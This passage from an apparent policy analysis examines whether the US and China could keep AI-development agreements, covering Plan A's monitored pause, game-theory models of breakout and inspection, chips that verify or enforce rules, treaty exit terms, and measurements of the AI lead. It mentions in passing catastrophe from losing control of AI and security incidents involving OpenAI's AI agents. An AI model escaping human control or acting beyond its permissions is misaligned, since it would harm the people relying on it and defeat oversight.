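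CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, uses "restraint" differently, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy at home. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. A country that followed this policy for years might earn a reputation that made its promises easier to believe. But Lonergan and Jensen also favour lighter regulation and more investment in AI, which could widen the lead that worries rivals. They also describe the first year of Donald Trump's second term as marked by overseas raids and threats of land grabs, a record that would weaken an American promise to respect sovereignty.

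Another objection is that rivals would ask for reassurance in order to gain ground. According to NIPP, China knows it is behind in several critical areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. This objection is stronger against limits on the pace of development than against a promise about how to use AI, but it does apply to guarantees that would keep American systems from having certain abilities. Patell and Guest themselves worry that once the United States could bind itself reliably, adversaries might pressure it into commitments that go well beyond respect for sovereignty.

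### Binding through institutions

A leading state could also bind itself by joining institutions with the states it might otherwise dominate. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry developed this idea in *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars used their power. A winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. To build such an order, it has to overcome their fear of domination and abandonment by accepting shared rules and regular consultation. In return, the weaker states cooperate, and the winner gets arrangements that may still serve it after its advantage fades.

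The end of the Cold War tested this account. Neorealists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected America's alliances to lose influence once the Soviet threat was gone. Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, argued that the alliances kept their influence because institutions bind their members, which neorealists had overlooked. The United States stayed in these alliances when it was far stronger than any other country, which is some evidence that a dominant state can accept limits.

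An AI institution could outlast the government that joined it, which would help with the problem of changing aims. Joint bodies would also give B's officials regular contact with the people making decisions in A. But America's alliances are weaker evidence that it could reassure China, because they mostly bound it to countries it had no wish to attack, and NATO was directed against its main rival at the time. The United States also gave up fairly little by staying in them, and it has often avoided tying itself too tightly to international rules.

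Ikenberry's reasoning also depends partly on the leader expecting its advantage to fade. A winner that foresees its decline has reason to trade some of its present power for rules that will protect it later. A state that expected AI to make it permanently dominant would have much less to gain from that trade, though it might still accept the rules if it wasn't certain its lead would last.

Ikenberry later acknowledged in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* that the American-led order was in crisis and that agreements on trade, arms control and human rights seemed to be weakening, though he still expected the order to last. A lagging AI power would worry more immediately about how quickly the leader could leave an agreement. A NATO member can withdraw by giving a year's notice. If AI research were moving fast enough, a leader bound by similar terms could be much further ahead by the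 end of that year.

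## The case for monitored limits that leave time to respond

A lagging state may not need to trust the leader if it can count on having time to respond. On this view, a concert can last as long as the other members can detect and answer any breakout before the state responsible gains from it. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a state that had agreed to hold back, and the response window is the time the others have to detect and answer it. Members would rely more on inspections and chip records than on one another's intentions, and each would keep the ability to restart its own AI programme.

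### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out a detailed scheme of this kind, called Plan A. The research group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

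The two countries agree in 2029 not to race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when their AI systems match top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train new systems only in audited facilities. Researchers also have to work openly.

According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips under the plan. The plan allows one or two years to develop the verification technology and assumes about ten years will pass before anyone can build computing power that others cannot track.

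The missing 1.5 per cent could matter more than it seems to. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement also depends on finding chips, point out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. If the world's stock of chips doubled every six months and the untracked share stayed at 1.5 per cent, after three years the untracked chips would equal 96 per cent of the original stock.

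### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan uses a model to test whether agreements like Plan A could last. In the model, a leader and a follower are six months apart. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods by routes such as publication or copying. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

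If the follower's own research moves at speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*. Once the leader stops, the follower needs

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

months to catch up. Suppose its own research covers 1 unit of progress a month and diffusion adds 3.9, which is just enough to keep pace with a leader moving at 4.9. The leader's six-month lead is then 29.4 units, and *δ* is about 0.13. If the leader stops, the follower at first closes the gap at 4.9 units a month. When half the gap is left, it moves at only about 2.9, and by the end it is down to 1. It catches up after 12 months instead of six.

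Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By Gan's reasoning, it may take longer, because a follower that has relied on copying loses its main source of progress when the leader stops, but the follower would still catch up eventually.

In Gan's simulations, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A 12-month pause lowers this to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses and 27 per cent if both do. But a shared pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These low figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If it does not, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

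### What would deter a breakout

A shared pause gives each government a reason to cheat. Gan assigns each a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other never responds, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is another Prisoners' Dilemma, but it is played only once, so monitoring has to deter cheating, as the threat of future punishment did in the earlier repeated game.

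The payoffs come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over AI is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A shared pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

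A country that cheats and is caught in time gets a payoff of 1.0, because the other country restarts its programme and the two race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. If inspectors would make an average of *m* findings a month, they catch a breakout within a response window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). To deter cheating, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. For a 12-month window, the minimum is about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months.

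Monitoring at this level lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, or about 0.86 in this case. Neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference in payoff between a shared pause and a race, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. If the window to respond is shorter than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

This standard is lower than many governments would accept. In the model, it makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent the full 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, each would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

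Detection also deters cheating only if the victim would really respond. In the example it would, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But if racing is very dangerous, the victim may prefer to lose. Gan also runs the game with the much higher risks from his own simulations, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the leader's threat to be believable. Fear of losing control of AI gives a leading state a reason for restraint, but it can also make it harder for that state to deter cheating.

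### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheats after two years therefore starts just as far behind as one that cheats on the first day, but does research four times as fast.

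| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, although neither country has cheated and the gap between them is unchanged. A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would do better to race than to accept enough monitoring. Inspection standards also go out of date. A system that took ten months to detect a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the breakout began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the system detected it.

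The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement remains worthwhile through month 31.8. Less than five months of the proposed three-year pause then remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worthwhile. The date becomes month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm or computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

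The countries can also gain time by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check. In Gan's example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. That makes the agreement slightly more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

All of these dates come well before the end of Plan A's planned five-year pause. The most direct remedy would be to limit the number of chips as well as their use. In the model, the follower's catch-up time falls only because computing power grows, so a freeze on new chips would stop it from falling. But both countries would then have to give up the other uses of the new chips, such as running existing AI systems for customers.

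### Why equality makes it harder

Equality between the members makes this kind of agreement harder to keep. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and no longer relies on diffusion. It can then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could not begin at the original cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

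At the original cost, an agreement could begin only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead of this follower. If the follower had half the leader's computing power, a lead of 7.3 months would be enough.

When the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement could work. If the cheat needed a 12-month lead, an agreement could last until month 12.4, and if it needed an 18-month lead, until month 22.8.

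On this view, a lead protects the agreement because the follower has to catch up before it can gain from cheating. The pessimistic case instead treats equality as what holds a concert together. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* that Plan A would let many companies and countries get close to the frontier so that nobody could monopolise superintelligence. If so, the plan would also leave each country less time to respond to the others.

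But inequality can also weaken the agreement, because the follower gains less from restraint if it expects the leader to dominate any shared outcome. When the leader expects 55 per cent of strategic control instead of half, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it falls to month 2.9. A larger lead in AI would probably increase both the leader's share and the follower's catch-up time. Gan does not model the two together, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

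### How far to trust the dates

Gan does not offer month 18.9 as a forecast. The values he assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the catch-up times come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. To match those judgments, the follower has to get 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and be only as productive in its own research as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. That describes a very weak rival, so if China does much more research of its own, the shorter windows in the previous section are a better guide.

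For a concert threatened by a runaway leader, Gan's weakest assumption is that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Gan derives the follower's catch-up time but assumes the 12-month window. If growing computing power shortens that window too, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If the leader needed only six months of secret work to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement would fail from the start, because the follower needs 6.89 months.

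A breakout by the follower may also matter less than the game implies. If the leader ignored a breakout for the entire three-year pause, the follower would pass the leader's frozen position. But the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower's breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for making threats. If all that matters is who gets there first, only the leader's cheating would threaten the agreement.

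The game also leaves out false alarms and renegotiation, and racing remains a possible outcome even when cooperation would work. The direction of the main result is more dependable than the dates, because in every version of the model where members have any time to respond, they have less after two years.

### Checking the rules or building them into chips

Inspectors would need a way to check how AI chips are used. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes chips with an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove how someone had used the chip or block certain uses. Nobody has yet built a version that rival governments would trust.

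States could use these chips only for verification. Each state would prove that it was following the rules, and if one stopped providing proof, the others would retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules too. Alternatively, the chips could enforce the rules, for example by blocking the training of any system above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks. The chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the members had signed them with a cryptographic key.

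Enforcement is attractive when one member may pull ahead, because the leader could not suddenly leave the agreement. It could start making ordinary chips again, but that would take time and give the others warning.

Aarne and Petrie compare the two designs with a simple condition. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race be worth *V*. If a race carries a probability *r* of catastrophe, and a state that cheats first goes on to win with probability *p*, cheating does not pay as long as

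*V*(1 − *r*)*p* < 1.

With *V*, the value of winning, at 1.5 and *r* at 10 per cent, the agreement is stable if *p* is below 0.74. If *V* is 2, *p* must be below 0.56.

When chips only verify compliance, the other state can start racing as soon as it detects cheating, so *p* should stay fairly close to a half. If *p* is 0.6, the left side of the condition is 0.81 and the agreement holds. When chips enforce the rules, one state might secretly find a flaw that lets it unlock all its own chips while its rival's stay locked. If that raised *p* to 0.9, the left side would be about 1.2 and cheating would be worthwhile. The rival might also be unable to fix the flaw, because the cheating state could refuse to sign the update.

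Agreements that rely on verification have the opposite weakness. They leave all the chips usable for forbidden work, so if one collapses, a very fast and dangerous race could begin at once. If a few hours of cheating were enough to gain a decisive advantage, detection would come too late, and only chips built to block forbidden work could help. Aarne and Petrie think such a quick advantage is implausible at present, and they expect verification to be more stable overall.

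The same condition shows how a growing lead could break either kind of agreement. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race and values victory at 1.5. It will accept an agreement between equals only if it thinks a race carries at least a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe. If its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, that threshold rises to 26 per cent. If it puts the risk above a third, it will keep to the agreement even if it is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive to the leader.

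Their model probably overstates how stable agreements would be, because it treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe. They admit that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Such states have less to fear from a race than the model assumes.

The hardware would be difficult to trust for more ordinary reasons. Each side might suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. They could put a processor from each country in every chip and require both to agree, or each could build the protective cases for the other's chips. They would also have to test samples. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, examining one chip in every thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. That might reveal a large secret training project, but a thief who wanted to copy a single powerful model might need to tamper with only one chip. A government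 could also claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre.

### Terms for unequal members

Limits on the size of training runs would not stop one member from pulling ahead by automating its research, as state A did in the example at the start. Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to preserve a balance despite this. States could cap their total computing power in data centres, which would require good tracking of chips but no special hardware. They could also cap the abilities of their AI systems, but this would require tests that a determined state could not fool, which would be very hard to design.

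The leader could also share its best models. Secure chips would let the lagging state use a model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not later withdraw access. Or each side could hold the power to shut down much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this veto often, but think it would give the lagging state leverage to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. Either government could also use the veto to blackmail the other.

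A leading state would much prefer to promise only to respect other states' security. The lagging state has reason to insist on a balance early, while its military and economic strength still gives it influence. If it accepts the weaker promise and waits, it may be far behind when new weapons appear that the promise does not cover.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would do more than preserve a balance. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing systems exceed the higher limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that many operations to train. States would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

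The draft also restricts research, which closes the gap that state A used. Scher and colleagues note that each year better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. A single invention can do much more. The design behind modern language models, for example, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would enforce the restrictions through intelligence work, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Enforcement is easier than it sounds because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but checking what people are thinking about is still much harder than counting chips.

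The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that ran the agreement, and other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. That is a larger sacrifice than Gan's pause would require, since the pause would preserve the lead. An American government that did not greatly fear superintelligence would have little reason to make it.

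Weaker states would have less say but would have to follow the same limits. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the two powers alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions, and those that tried to build superintelligence could face efforts to disrupt their work.

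Scher and colleagues worry that even a member state could break out of the agreement quickly, because the chips would still exist. If the members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state that cheated might need ten years or more to rebuild. The draft does not require this, because its designers wanted to keep today's AI in use. The fear of future betrayal that the agreement is supposed to remove could also persist, since the designers concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

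### What inspection gives away

Inspection can make a state less secure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because a state may have to reveal things that would help its rival in order to prove that it is complying. For AI, these include the leading state's training methods and a complete list of data centres, which would be useful to anyone planning to attack them.

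Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm from leaks. In his model, the agreement becomes impossible from the start if the cost of monitoring rises from 27 to above 47 per unit. Leaks that hurt each country about three-quarters as much as the inspections cost would therefore be enough to prevent a deal.

Leaks would also speed up diffusion. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion gives a paused leader almost three more months before the follower catches up. Inspections that exposed the leader's methods would have the opposite effect, shortening the response window they were meant to protect. Plan A's demand for open research carries the same risk, although openness would also make secret work easier to notice.

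Inspections would not burden both states equally. The leader has more valuable methods to lose, while the lagging state may be more afraid of revealing where its data centres are. Each could reasonably suspect the other of wanting inspections to learn these secrets rather than to check compliance.

Hardware might reduce how much monitoring reveals. Aarne and Petrie hope that their chips could prove a narrow claim, such as the size of a training run, without revealing anything else. The chips' owner would always know what was being proved and could refuse. This is the best answer to Coe and Vaynman's objection, but it depends on technology that does not yet exist in a form both sides would accept. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first, so an agreement would probably reveal the most in its early years.

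### How the limits would end

States are more likely to accept limits if they know how those limits could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None of them defines when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty would end. Their exit provisions mainly cover members leaving early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal because of "extraordinary events". North Korea used a similar clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members do not recognise its departure.

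Finke considers a limit on the computing power used in training, signed by China and the NATO countries, and assumes that the members cannot shut down one another's chips. Good conditions for raising the limit would reflect the real danger, be easy to check, respect each state's independence and have some precedent. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might reject its verdict.

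Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after researchers had years of success in making AI safe and agreed that their methods worked, among other conditions. They suggest that a jointly monitored international AI project could also be a condition. Finke warns that any country required to take part in that project could keep the restrictions in force by refusing. A country that benefited from the existing ranking of powers would have a reason to refuse.

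Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

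The notice period would give less protection against another member. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and that a limit on computing power would not stop algorithms from improving. If American researchers found a way to speed up their work dramatically within the limit, China could give notice but would have to wait four months while the gap grew. The United States could also use the clause to free itself just as its lead became valuable.

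An open withdrawal is safer than a secret breakout because the other members can begin preparing the same day. Chips that enforced the rules would make even an open withdrawal difficult, since a departing state could not unlock them without the others' consent. But the harder it is for a leader to leave, the more each state has to trust, when it joins, that it will never need to leave.

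## How large the AI lead is and whether automated research would widen it

The protection that four months' notice would give depends on the size of the lead and how fast it is changing. By most measurements, the best Chinese AI models perform about as well as the best American ones did four to eight months earlier, and that gap showed no clear trend up to mid-2026. But if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a lead of the same length could make the two countries much more unequal.

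### What the measurements compare

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the American lead on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds how long ago the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lead averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest early on because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. Finke thinks small changes in this gap may make a large difference to states' incentives when they sign an agreement.

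A second comparison covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, from January to May 2026. This estimate uses a lenient rule that counts an open model as caught up once the data no longer clearly show that it is worse. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The stricter figure is closer to what the point gap implies, since the frontier rises by about 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to gain eight.

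The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older (CAISI 2026). CAISI chose its tests in advance and did not make all of them public. DeepSeek's own results implied a shorter lag of about two months.

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

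Other tests suggest near parity. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding from October 2026 that the top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench tests, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The best US score was 83.4 and the best Chinese score was 81.1. But tests on which both sides do well reveal little about harder work. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by six percentage points on a science exam but by 34 on a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language.

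In late November, the leading American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and the leading Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The index had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. The LiveBench result is therefore weak evidence that China has nearly caught up.

Cyberattack skills are especially relevant to a concert because members might use them for sabotage. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. On short tasks, it matched American models released four months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched an American model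 released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

AISI regards the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they include no active defenders. It also cautions that the results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large gains that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The next Chinese models did not clearly continue the narrowing. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, significantly below the most recent frontier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's separate cyber index to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

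### What released models leave out

These comparisons mostly cover models that companies have released. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. This matters for a concert because a laboratory can immediately use an unreleased model for its own research.

If American companies used their best models privately for three months before release, and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a measured lead of seven months would mean a true lead of ten. Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would offset some of this. But open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The true American lead is therefore more likely to exceed the public figures than to fall below them.

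### Seven months at different speeds

Suppose state A is seven months ahead of state B, and capability is measured by something that can double, such as the amount of research an AI system can do in a day. If A's capability doubles every four months and B follows the same path seven months later, A is always 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as capable as B. If unreleased models made the true lead ten months, A would be about 5.7 times as capable.

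Now suppose that A's AI systems start to speed up its research. The first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 20(1 − 0.8ⁿ)

months. B goes through the same acceleration seven months later. From month 7 onward, A's capability at month *t* is

((27 − *t*)/(20 − *t*))^3.1

times B's.

| Month | A's capability | B's capability | A's capability as a multiple of B's |
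|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 14 | 42 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 18 | 1,277 | 12 | 107 |

A's lead is seven months in every row, so an observer who tracked only the lead in months would see no change while A went from 3.4 to 107 times as capable as B. An observer who tracked the ratio would also get little warning, since it is still only about 5 at month 10.

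If B kept doubling its capability every four months and never accelerated, A's lead measured in months would change little. By month 18, A would be 190 times as capable as B, but it would have passed the level B had reached by then less than nine months earlier, so its lead would have grown by less than two months.

The formula implies an infinite number of doublings by month 20, so the last row of the table is not a forecast. In practice, shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow A down before then. How unequal the two states became would depend largely on how soon that happened.

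### Whether the acceleration has begun

The strongest sign of acceleration is Anthropic's September 2026 report that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company found no sustained doubling of its research speed.

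These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. By the same reasoning, automating 50 per cent of the work would at most double the pace, and automating 90 per cent would at most increase it tenfold. This calculation leaves out the help that AI gives people with the remaining work, but it shows how a company could automate a large share of its research before the pace rose much, and then speed up quickly as it automated the rest.

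Public test results do not yet show each AI improvement speeding up the next. Growth in the best score on Epoch AI's index sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But Epoch finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, and it would probably have curved upward if improvements were compounding. However, the index does not measure useful work directly, so equal gains in points may not be equal gains in research ability.

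The gap between the United States and China also stayed about the same. In data Epoch AI published with its comparison of open and closed models, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.7 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by almost exactly the same amount. If the leader's progress had been accelerating, its lead in points should have grown, even if its lead in months stayed the same.

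Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. How strong they need to be depends on how much harder each improvement is to find. If each doubling of capability makes research *f* times as fast, but the next doubling requires *g* times as much research, then each doubling takes *g*/*f* times as long as the one before.

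In the example of A and B, *g*/*f* is 0.8, so each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last. If each doubling required 50 per cent more research than the last, research speed would have to increase by a factor of almost 1.9 per doubling to produce that acceleration. If it increased by a factor of only 1.35, each doubling would take 11 per cent longer than the last, unless the company kept adding staff and chips. A seven-month lead would then become less valuable over time.

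The writer Ramez Naam was also sceptical in September, partly because he saw no improvement in OpenAI's models on real research tasks. But a paper by more than 20 researchers, which the magazine *Exame* reported on that month, included tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even then, the slowest remaining steps could hold research back. However, 2028 is well within the five-year agreement that Finke recommends, so negotiators could not assume that research would keep its present pace for the whole term.

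On this evidence, AI is already speeding up some research, but recursive improvement strong enough to put one state well ahead of the others has probably not begun. That judgment could soon be out of date, since Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

### What would narrow the lead

Diffusion has probably limited the lead. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

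Better safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If they are right, the leader has some control over how fast its rivals follow. It could slow them further by keeping its best systems for internal research, since rivals need access to a model to distil it. A government that wanted to pull ahead would have good reason to do this just when automated research began to produce results.

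Theft could get around such secrecy, but it would narrow the lead less as research sped up. A state that stole the weights of the leader's best model would draw level if it could run the model immediately. If it needed four months to put the model to use, and capability doubled every four months, the leader would by then be twice as capable as the thief. In the accelerating example, if B stole A's model at month 14 and had it working by month 18, A would by then be 30 times as capable as B.

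The lagging state also needs enough computing power to use what it copies. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3.2, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. China has stayed within months of the frontier despite such differences, so its developers must have made up for some of the shortage with better methods or copying. This may become harder if AI systems replace human researchers, because a country's chips would then limit how many researchers it could run.

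Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, sees advanced chips and memory as China's main constraint. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China's advantages in electricity, data and talent would not let it overtake the United States during a slowdown. Abundant electricity can run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced ones China lacks. The talent advantage is also doubtful, since of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

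New American restrictions have made the shortage worse. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Tom's Hardware estimates that the overall lag could grow to nine months, but it gives no method and treats Barry's cyber result as a measure of general capability. Chinese chips are unlikely to make up for the shortage soon. Huawei's next AI chip can perform up to 2 quadrillion operations a second (2 petaflops), while Nvidia's Rubin can perform up to 50 quadrillion.

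A shortage of chips could also slow the leader. Automated researchers need chips to run experiments, and companies need the same chips to serve customers. If experiments became the bottleneck, more capable automated researchers would spend more of their time waiting, and research would speed up less.

The leader could also slow down voluntarily. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and announced a broader pause in September, after security incidents involving its AI agents. If rivals kept working, a two-week halt to all frontier work would reduce a seven-month lead by half a month at most, and a longer pause would reduce it further.

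Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian believes that fear of losing to China leads Americans to seize on signs that China is catching up, so even a large lead does not make them feel safe. If so, the United States might keep widening its lead in order to slow down later but never do so, and China would see only the growing lead.

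### When a lead becomes unrecoverable

A lead is unrecoverable if the lagging state could not close it through any effort or copying available to it. A long delay in catching up does not prove that a lead is unrecoverable. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, but the gap later fell to as little as four months.

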